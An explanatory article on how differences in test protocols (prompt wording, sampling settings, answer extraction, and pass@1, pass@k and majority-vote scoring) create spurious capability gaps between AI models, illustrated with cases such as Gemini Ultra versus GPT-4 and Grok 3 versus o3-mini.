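# False Capability Gaps Between AI Models Caused by Differences in How Tests Are Scored and Reported

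## How a test turns a model into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks together with a rule for marking the answers. AI developers and outside testers run language models on benchmarks and publish the share of questions each model gets right. Readers then compare the percentages and conclude that one model is more capable than another. That conclusion holds only if the testers produced both percentages in the same way, and even on simple tests they tend not to. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, looked at four popular programs for running one multiple-choice science test and found that no two used the same combination of instructions and settings.

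The protocol is everything about a test run except the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term to cover which questions to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. A score that a developer reports for its own model is a first-party result, and a score that anyone else reports for that model is a third-party result. The two often come from different protocols.

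### One question, from prompt to percentage

GPQA-Diamond, the test that Epoch AI examined, is a convenient example because running it takes little more than a prompt, a question and four answer options. David Rein and colleagues collected 448 such questions from specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and had web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both checking experts got right and most outsiders got wrong. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

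A model's score depends on which questions it is given. A percentage on the 448-question GPQA set is not comparable with one on the 198-question GPQA-Diamond subset, and some test software also lets the tester run a single subject. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and found the chemistry questions particularly hard for them. Testing on chemistry alone would therefore lower most models' scores, even though the models were the same.

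Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of an open collection of ready-made tests, includes one of the questions as a sample. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A state with a shorter lifetime has a less precise energy. A lifetime of 10⁻⁹ seconds makes the energy uncertain by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, so only the difference of 10⁻⁴ is large enough.

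An evaluation library, which many papers call a harness, is software that puts test questions to a model and scores the replies. It wraps this question in a prompt, which may ask for only a letter or for step-by-step working first. The library also sets the order of the options. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a developer's account of its own test runs, describes a shuffle computed from the question's text, which puts the options in the same order every time.

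The tester also chooses the sampling settings. A language model writes its reply in small pieces of text called tokens, drawing each one at random from a list of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Epoch AI leaves temperature at each developer's default. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason at length first, unless the developer recommends another value, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Replies can vary even at a temperature of 0, because servers process requests in batches and the batching can change the output. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they write before they answer.

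Tools and budget matter less here than in tests where a model acts as an agent, but testers still have to choose them. Web search would turn GPQA-Diamond into a different test, so developers usually report scores without tools. The budget is a cap on reply length. Artificial Analysis allows direct-answer models 16,384 tokens and gives reasoning models as much as their developers permit. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run on GPQA-Diamond, so it excluded hosting companies with lower limits. Another host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the reasoning-effort setting that Epoch AI sent through an intermediary, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

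An attempt is one independent run of the model on a question. Liquid AI makes five attempts per question, which gives 990 replies for each model configuration. Epoch AI makes 16 for most models. Inspect Evals defaults to four, but its published results use one. Some attempts fail for technical reasons, such as an overloaded server. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and then reviews it by hand. In an experiment comparing hosts, Epoch AI retried three times and then marked the question wrong.

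Suppose the model replies with three paragraphs about lifetimes and energies and ends with "Answer: A". Answer extraction is the step that picks the A out of the text. Artificial Analysis searches for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, tries eight looser patterns if that fails, and keeps the last match so that a model can correct itself. Epoch AI gives no points when the answer is not in the required form. Yi-34B-Chat, an older Chinese model, averaged 15% over 16 runs under that rule, ten percentage points below random guessing. That score reflects how the model formats its answers at least as much as what it knows about science.

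The grader then decides whether the extracted answer is right. If the answer is a letter, the grader compares it with the answer key. Other benchmarks need software tests, a person or a second language model to grade answers. Finally, Liquid AI divides the number of correct replies by the total, 990, and publishes the result as pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt at a question succeeds. With one attempt per question, each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point.

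*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) writes this chain as a single function whose inputs are the questions, the prompting, the sampling strategy, the parsing and scoring rule, the model, and a noise term. A reader who treats the resulting score as a property of the model assumes that all the other inputs stayed the same.

### What a reported gap consists of

Suppose one tester runs model A under protocol P and another runs model B under protocol Q. Write s(A, P) for the score A would average under P if the tester could go on asking fresh questions of the same kind for ever. The difference between the two published scores then splits into three parts:

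reported gap = real difference + protocol difference + chance

real difference = s(A, Q) − s(B, Q)

protocol difference = s(A, P) − s(A, Q)

The real difference is between two models' scores under the same protocol, and the protocol difference is between one model's scores under two protocols. A spurious gap is a difference between two models' reported scores that shrinks or vanishes when both are tested in the same way. Testers can check for one by rerunning model A under Q, the other model's protocol. This reduces the protocol difference to zero and shows how much of the gap remains.

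GPT-5.1's scores show how large a gap the protocol can create. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) reported 88.1% on GPQA-Diamond with reasoning effort set to high, while Inspect Evals lists the same model at 65.2%. Because both scores are for the same model and chance accounts for only a few points on a test of this length, most of the 22.9-point gap must come from the protocol. The most likely cause is reasoning effort. Inspect Evals does not state the setting it used, but GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning, and it finished the 198 questions in about two minutes, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70.

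The same results put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 71.7%. GPT-5.1 is 6.5 points behind Claude if a reader uses the 65.2% score, but 16.4 points ahead if the reader uses OpenAI's own figure. Neither comparison settles which model is better at science questions. Testing both models with the same evaluation library does not guarantee equal protocols, because any setting the tester leaves unset falls back to each developer's default, so a common protocol has to specify every setting that affects the score.

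The result of the test can depend on the common protocol chosen. A prompt that suits B may suit A badly, and then the rerun replaces one unfair comparison with another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with this by separating the marking of replies from their generation. Testers should always mark every model's replies by the same criteria, but how strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to learn the most that each model can do, they need elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance during a test. The best prompt may differ from model to model, so testers should hold the effort and the budget equal instead. Anyone who claims a "real difference" should therefore state the conditions under which it holds.

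Two other faults can mislead readers, and rerunning the test does not fix them. If test questions leaked into a model's training data, its score may be inflated under any protocol that uses those questions. A benchmark may also measure something other than the ability its name suggests, even when the models are compared fairly.

### How much chance can do

Chance affects a score in two ways. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers, which change from one attempt to the next, from the noise in the choice of questions. The second kind is easy to overlook because it affects even a model that always gives the same answer. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If the test's makers had drawn 100 different questions of the same kind, either count could easily have moved by five, so the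 two-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the distance by which a score typically misses its long-run value. For a test marked right or wrong with one attempt per question, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is the 95% confidence interval. On GPQA-Diamond at 77% correct, p(1 − p) is 0.177. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives 0.030, or three percentage points. The confidence interval runs from about 71% to 83%.

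Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That range is one standard error either side of 77%, and Epoch AI reports that the differences were not statistically significant. The standard error somewhat overstates the uncertainty in comparing these settings, because they were all tested on the same 198 questions. But Epoch AI also saw about as much variation when it kept the implementation unchanged, which is stronger evidence that these results don't justify ranking the prompts.

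A difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score alone, because both scores carry error. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so two published percentages near 77% have to differ by about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question reduces this margin, since models tend to struggle with the same questions. More attempts at each question also reduce it. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a 198-question test with one attempt per question will detect a true difference four times in five only if the difference is at least 13.2 points. With ten attempts per question, the minimum falls to 7.5 points. Further attempts help less and less, because they average out the noise in the answers but not the noise in the choice of questions.

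Whether that second kind of noise should count depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. Someone who says that one model "knows more science" is making a claim about the wider population, so they need the wider error bars.

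These margins are large next to the gaps that decide rankings. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first and second, with 96.3% and 96.1% at different effort settings, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash third, with 95.3%. The standard error at 96% is smaller, about 1.4 points, but first and third place are only one point apart, or two questions. On September 1, the top three in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent ranking, were also within a point of each other. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have bunched at the top. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, makes the general point that when one model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

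Error bars also help identify protocol differences. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. The 10-point gap is too large to be chance. Epoch AI attributes it to differences in evaluation settings, but could not say which ones because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature. Gaps this large look uncommon on this benchmark. When Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models, one per developer, with its own runs, the largest disagreement was 2.8 points and none was statistically significant. But both sides used the same questions, so the standard errors of 2 to 3 points in that comparison overstate the relevant noise, and a protocol difference of a few points could have gone undetected.

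Adding questions to a test reduces chance error but not differences caused by the protocol. In simulations, Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the number of questions grows, because they narrow around a figure that still depends on one prompt and one grader. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing's four prompt variants gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. That 1.4-point difference is smaller than the standard error of 2.5 points on a 198-question test. With 14,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and the same difference, caused entirely by wording, would look like a solid lead of one model over another.

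## One attempt, many attempts and majority votes

Liquid AI makes five attempts at each GPQA-Diamond question and publishes the average. A tester with the same five replies could instead count a question as solved if any reply is right, only if all five are right, or if the most common answer is right. The model would get a different score under each rule.

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given question succeeds. The usual measures are then:

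- pass@1, which is p averaged over all the questions.
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for the question is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. It measures reliability.
- Majority vote, or cons@k (for "consensus"). The model answers k times and the grader marks only the most common answer. The result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p.
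- Best-of-k with a selector. The model answers k times, a selector picks one reply, and the grader marks only that reply. The selector may be a second model, or simply the probability that the model itself assigned to each reply.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) scored one model in three ways. They introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. A version called Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and the researchers submitted the one with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they counted a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passed the tests, the score was 77.5%. Getting 77.5% with a single submission per problem would require picking a working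 program every time there was one. Programmers with no tests to run would get something like 44.5%.

The same paper's figures for two older open models show how mismatched measures could reverse a ranking. GPT-J scored 11.6% at pass@1 and 27.7% at pass@100, while GPT-Neo scored 6.4% and 21.3%. GPT-J is ahead on both measures, but comparing its pass@1 with GPT-Neo's pass@100 would put GPT-Neo almost ten points ahead.

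### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success. This is right on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the total is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts per problem, with n larger than k (they used n = 200 for k up to 100). They count the number c that succeed and average this quantity over the problems:

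pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the n recorded attempts contain C(n, k) groups of k. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures. One minus the ratio of the second count to the first is therefore the share of groups with at least one success. Because the attempts are independent, each group has at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected share is the same, so the estimator is unbiased. The estimate also no longer depends on which k attempts came first.

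If a model solves a problem on 7% of attempts, its true pass@10 is 51.6%. Ten attempts give an estimate of either 0 or 100%, with a standard error of 50 points. Using the formula with 200 attempts reduces the standard error to about 9 points. On a test of 164 such problems, the standard error of the overall score falls from 3.9 points to 0.7. Most of the gain comes from making more attempts, since splitting the 200 into twenty groups of ten and averaging the results would already reduce the error for one problem to 11 points.

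Chen and colleagues prove that estimating p as c/n and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased result. With five attempts, three successes and k = 2, this method gives 0.84, while the correct formula gives 0.9. Its estimates are too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

AISBench's *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, the documentation of an evaluation library, explains the unbiased estimator and its lower noise, but the library requires n to equal k. That leaves a single group of k, so the formula reduces to plain counting and loses this benefit.

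For k = 1 the formula is c/n, the share of attempts that succeeded. Testers can therefore compare a pass@1 based on 20 attempts per problem with one based on 200, as long as they allow for the wider error bars on the smaller sample. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that developers of code models mostly report pass@1 but differ widely in n. The team behind StarCoder used 200 attempts for open models and 20 for models it reached through a company's API.

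The best temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes each program less likely to be correct but makes the set more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one program has to succeed. A tester who computes both scores from one batch, sampled at a single temperature, will therefore usually understate at least one.

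### How a ranking flips

Suppose model A solves every question with probability 0.4. Model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 64% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.4% | 50% |
| pass^4 | 2.6% | 50% |
| cons@64, A's wrong answers scattered | over 99% | 50% |
| cons@64, A's wrong answers all the same | about 5% | 50% |

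B's score never changes because B gets the same result each time a question is repeated. A's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. A is ahead at pass@2, with a score of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. With ten attempts, its chance of missing a question is only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If the task requires four successes in a row, A's chance of passing is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%.

The two rows for voting assume 64 votes per question. In the first row, A's errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each with about 10% of the votes. The right answer gets about 40% and wins almost every time. In the second row, A always makes the same mistake, so one wrong answer gets about 60% of the votes and the right answer rarely wins. Voting helps a model when its right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and lowers its score when one wrong answer is more common than the right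 one.

The name cons@k can also refer to different scoring rules. AISBench counts a question as solved only if more than half of the attempts are correct, whereas most papers require only that the correct answer be the most common one. A would score about 4% at cons@64 under AISBench's rule, no matter how scattered its wrong answers were, but over 99% under the usual rule if they were scattered.

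### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google presented Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 32-attempt score on MMLU with GPT-4's 5-shot score. In a 5-shot test, the prompt includes five solved examples and the model answers once. The two scores therefore came from different prompts and different numbers of attempts.

An appendix to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), tests Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 with the same three procedures. With greedy sampling, where the model always takes the most likely next token and answers once, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% and GPT-4 scored 84.2%. With a majority vote over 32 reasoned answers, Gemini Ultra scored 85.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.3%. The third procedure, an "uncertainty-routed" vote that Google's researchers devised, uses the majority answer if enough of the 32 replies agree and the greedy answer otherwise. With this procedure, Gemini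 Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 stayed at 87.3%.

So the order of the two models reverses. With about 14,000 questions in MMLU, the greedy result is a tie, but GPT-4's 2.3-point lead and Gemini Ultra's 2.7-point lead are too large to be due to chance. Both leads come from comparisons that use 32 attempts, so "32 attempts" alone does not identify a protocol.

Google can reasonably defend the comparison because it tuned the agreement threshold for each model separately on validation questions, which gave GPT-4 the same opportunity to benefit. Routing also seems to reflect a real property of Gemini Ultra. Routing only chooses between the majority vote and the greedy answer, yet it beats both by at least five points. On a fair number of questions, one of the two must therefore have been right and the other wrong, and the level of agreement was a good guide to which. The claim that Gemini Ultra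 leads when both models use uncertainty routing is well supported, but the broader claim that it is better at MMLU is not, because its lead disappears under the two simpler procedures.

### Grok 3 and o3-mini

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. The launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported a score of 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The post identifies this as a cons@64 score and describes it as "our highest level of test-time compute". The next sentence gives Grok 3's scores on GPQA and a programming test without stating how many attempts they were based on.

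The argument was about which OpenAI score should be compared with the 93.3%. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee pointed out that people were comparing xAI's voting scores with a single-attempt score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. xAI had also published single-attempt scores for its own models.

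| Model, AIME 2025 | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

Grok 3 leads o3-mini by 6.7 points when their scores come from different columns of the table, but trails by 9.3 when both come from the pass@1 column. The same change moves Grok 3 mini from 4.2 points ahead to 4.6 behind.

The pass@1 column isn't a perfectly matched comparison either. xAI ran its own tests, while the o3-mini score came from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new mathematics competitions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes averaging four attempts per question, using each developer's recommended settings. AIME 2025 also has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and chance could explain a good part of a nine-point gap. Chance is much less likely to explain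 the 16 points that voting added to Grok 3's own score, because both figures come from the same model on the same questions.

AIME suits majority voting because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can spread over many values. On MMLU, which offers four options per question, a plain majority vote raised Gemini Ultra's score by only one point and GPT-4's by three. The models and the difficulty of the questions also differ, but the pattern is what we would expect from the example of model A.

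Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that o3-mini was "better in every eval". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used." LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts. Babuschkin had a point, because OpenAI had also published a chart with voting scores for some models and single-attempt scores for others. But Data Phoenix notes that OpenAI's chart gave the advantage to the losing model, showing o3-mini with one attempt beating the older o1 with 64 votes. That makes o3-mini's lead more convincing, whereas the mismatch in xAI's chart favoured the winner.

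Power's statement was also overstated. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini without the extra computation still outperformed o3-mini at high effort on the previous year's AIME, on GPQA and on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The false gap was in one comparison on one exam, and correcting it does not show which company had the better model.

Products can now hide the extra attempts. *Grok 4 Various Things* quotes Mati Roy, an xAI employee, explaining that the SuperGrok Heavy subscription runs several copies of Grok in parallel and compares their work to select the best response. The customer asks one question and sees one answer, so a tester could honestly label the result pass@1, even though it is also best-of-k with a selector. A table comparing that product with a rival's ordinary model would repeat the mismatch without a "cons@64" label to show it. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating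 Grok 4's math capabilities*, which combined several independently run competition tests, the ordinary Grok 4 had a modest lead, scoring 88% against 85% for the previous best models.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In the Gemini and Grok cases, readers could agree on what a fair comparison would be. A research dispute that began in 2025 is harder to settle, because the two sides can test both models in the same way and still disagree about which value of k matters.

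The dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training method behind most reasoning models. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of reply that led to correct answers more likely. This raises pass@1 scores, often steeply. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained models could solve any problems that the models they started from could not.

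They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using the same prompt, temperature and length limit for both versions, and plotted pass@k for k from one up to the hundreds. The trained models scored higher at small k. As k grew, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. In a separate run, one model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over the course of training, while its pass@256 fell.

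The explanation is similar to the example of models A and B, because training moved the model some way from A towards B. Yue and colleagues sorted the Minerva questions by how often each model solved them. After training, more questions had solve rates near 100%, fewer had low rates such as 10% or 20%, and more were never solved. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

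When k is large, a model may reach the right number by luck or bad reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read each model's replies to the hardest questions it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model gave at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 out of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024, the figures were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6, which is too few questions to support a firm conclusion. The programming results are stronger evidence against lucky guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

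Another possibility is that training only makes a model's replies less varied, in which case a higher temperature should restore the lost range. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. They also found that pass@k can detect new ability. A model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model beat its starting model at every k they plotted.

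*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this conclusion in its title, for training that follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether more training, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment would change the result.

Much of the disagreement is about what "ability" means. If a model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, its expected score on that question is 1% under pass@1 and 92% under pass@256. The pass@256 score is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a solution exists among the model's likely outputs. For someone using the model, going from 1% to 80% on pass@1 is an enormous improvement, and calling it mere "sampling efficiency" understates it. Both gaps between the models are real under their own measures, but it would be an error to report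 one as if it were the other.

### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, that pass@k makes rankings unstable when testers can run only a few attempts. They propose replacing it with an estimate of each model's underlying success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate.

Their method starts from a prior, a statement of what the tester believes before seeing any results. The default prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If a model then answers a question correctly in c of N attempts, the updated estimate of its success rate is

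q = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

Four successes in four attempts give 5/6 rather than certainty. The model's score is the average of q over the M questions in the test, and the uncertainty in that score is

σ = (1/M) √( Σ q(1 − q)/(N + 3) )

with the sum running over the questions. To compare two models, the tester divides the difference between their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A result of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the order is right. If the result is smaller, the models share a rank.

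With this default prior, the method always ranks models in the same order as ordinary average accuracy. It adds an uncertainty estimate that remains usable with few attempts, when the usual error bars can shrink to zero because a model happened to get everything right. It can also handle more than two outcomes, such as partial credit or a refusal, and use an older version's results as the prior for a new version. In simulations, a little of this earlier data improved rankings based on few attempts, but too much of it slowed their correction as new results came in.

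Hariri and colleagues first tried the method on simulated models with known success rates on 30 questions. Two of the models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts per question, the method ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time. Establishing this 1.3-point difference with 95% confidence took about 199 attempts per question, or roughly 6,000 replies from each model.

They then ran 20 real models 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions. On AIME 2025, the models fell into only 11 distinguishable ranks, with places three to five tied and places seven to eleven tied. For a group of eleven models, they also measured how many attempts it took for the ranking to settle into its final order. On HMMT 2025, ranking by the Bayesian score took 44 attempts on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49. On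 AIME 2025, the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 attempts.

This is good evidence against using pass@k as a noisy substitute for average accuracy. It is weaker evidence against pass@k itself, because the "final order" in these experiments is the order by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. A pass@8 ranking that differs from this order counts as not having converged, even if the difference isn't caused by noise. In the simulations, every measure eventually agreed on the order, but that agreement depends on which models are simulated. Even with unlimited attempts, pass@10 would rank model A above model B, while average accuracy would rank B above A.

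The method's uncertainty estimate also covers only the noise in a model's answers. It omits the noise from the choice of questions, which Wang describes and which can easily be larger on a 30-question competition.

### Which measure answers which question

Pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who asks a chatbot a question once and acts on the reply. It is also the sensible default for comparing models, because testers can estimate it well from relatively few attempts and don't have to choose a value of k.

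pass@k suits people who can check answers cheaply, such as a programmer with a good test suite or a mathematician with a proof checker, provided that k is a number of attempts they would really make. It also suits research into whether a model can produce a solution at all, and tests of dangerous abilities in which an attacker is free to keep trying. Where nobody can check the answers, pass@k promises more than users will get, and the relevant figure is best-of-k with the selector that they would actually use.

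Majority-vote scores measure a model combined with a voting procedure. They are the right scores for a product that works that way, and a fair comparison gives the rival the same number of votes or the same budget. For an agent that must handle the same kind of request thousands of times without supervision, pass^k is the most informative score. Model A has a pass@10 of 99.4%, but it fails at least once in four tries on 97% of tasks.

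Readers cannot convert a published average on one measure into a score on another. A model with a pass@1 of 40% could have a pass@10 anywhere from 40% to 99.4%. The low end applies if it always solves the same two-fifths of the questions and never solves the rest, and the high end applies if it has the same 40% chance on every question. To work out where a model falls in that range, readers need its number of successes on each question.

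## How the question is put to the model

Two testers can give the same model the same questions, allow the same number of attempts, and both report pass@1, but still get different scores because they word the prompt differently or choose different settings.

### Four ways to ask one question

GPQA-Diamond supplies a question and four options, and evaluation library developers decide what else goes in the prompt. Epoch AI listed the prompts that four libraries send to the model.

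| Library | Instruction | Request to reason | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | "What is the correct answer to this question:" | Yes, after the options | None | 0 for models reached through an API |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | End with a line giving "Answer:" and a letter | Yes, before the question | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D, placed after the options | No | None | 1.0 |
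| openbench (Groq) | End with a line giving "Answer:" and a letter | No | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The prompts in simple-evals and openbench are nearly identical, except that simple-evals adds "Think step by step before answering." A reasoning model will work through the problem with either prompt, but a model that answers directly may do worse with openbench because it isn't prompted to work through the problem before choosing a letter.

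A system message contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The simple-evals library sends a short, one-sentence system message to OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long one to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none to reasoning models. Two models tested "with simple-evals" may therefore have received different prompts.

### What each choice can do to a score

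The largest reported effects of wording and layout come from now-obsolete models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in prompt format moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, they tried 320 formats on 53 tasks and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Wording affects models differently because they have had different training. A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is also trained to follow requests. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives five versions of a multiple-choice prompt. One tells the model to answer with only the letter. Another contains no instruction and ends with "The answer is:". A base model can complete that sentence, but an instruction-tuned model may write a paragraph of explanation instead.

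Changing the system message can prevent a model from giving a readable answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics, has a default system message with an instruction to put the final answer in a typeset box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) replaced this message in a pilot test on MMLU with a differently worded request for a boxed letter, and 45% of the model's replies then contained no readable answer.

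Solved examples show the model what a good answer looks like, but they can also lower its score. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 40 questions of the 2023 AMC competition. Without examples, the model scored 51.0% on MATH-500 and 35.3% on AMC. With four examples from Qwen's own evaluation code, its MATH-500 score rose to 59.2% but its AMC score fell to 20.9%. With one example that the researchers had picked for training, it scored 75.4% on MATH-500 and 48.4% on AMC.

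Asking a model to reason step by step helps if it would otherwise answer immediately. It helps a reasoning model less, and telling such a model to reply with only a letter does less harm, because it has already finished reasoning when it writes the reply.

The order and labels of the options affect a model's score if the model favours certain positions or letters when it is unsure. A model that favours A scores higher when more of the correct answers are labelled A. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that changing the order of the options, or the method of selecting the model's answer, moved models by up to eight places in a ranking.

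The chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the system message, the user's question and the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models learn it during training, but base models may never have seen it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on MATH-500 with and without their official templates, allowing one attempt per question.

| Model | Without template | With template |
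|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct score almost the same without the template, but the instruction-tuned model leads by 21.6 points when the template is used. Each comparison tests both models under the same protocol, so an identical prompt doesn't guarantee a fair test.

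Leaving the template out can also lower scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models did worse when given the question without a template or instructions.

The same researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine small reasoning models on three mathematics tests, averaging over several runs. Scores moved by up to 15 points, and by up to 8 points when the researchers varied top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from the draw. Higher temperatures generally raised peak scores but made results less stable. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's AIME 2024 results differing by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

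Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, but it can badly bias a comparison between models. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 0.6 for two families of model. The average scores of Qwen2.5-Math models changed by less than two points. Those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, were 12 to 18 points lower at 0, because at that temperature it tends to repeat itself endlessly. Testing both at 0 will make the DeepSeek model look much weaker than it is in normal use.

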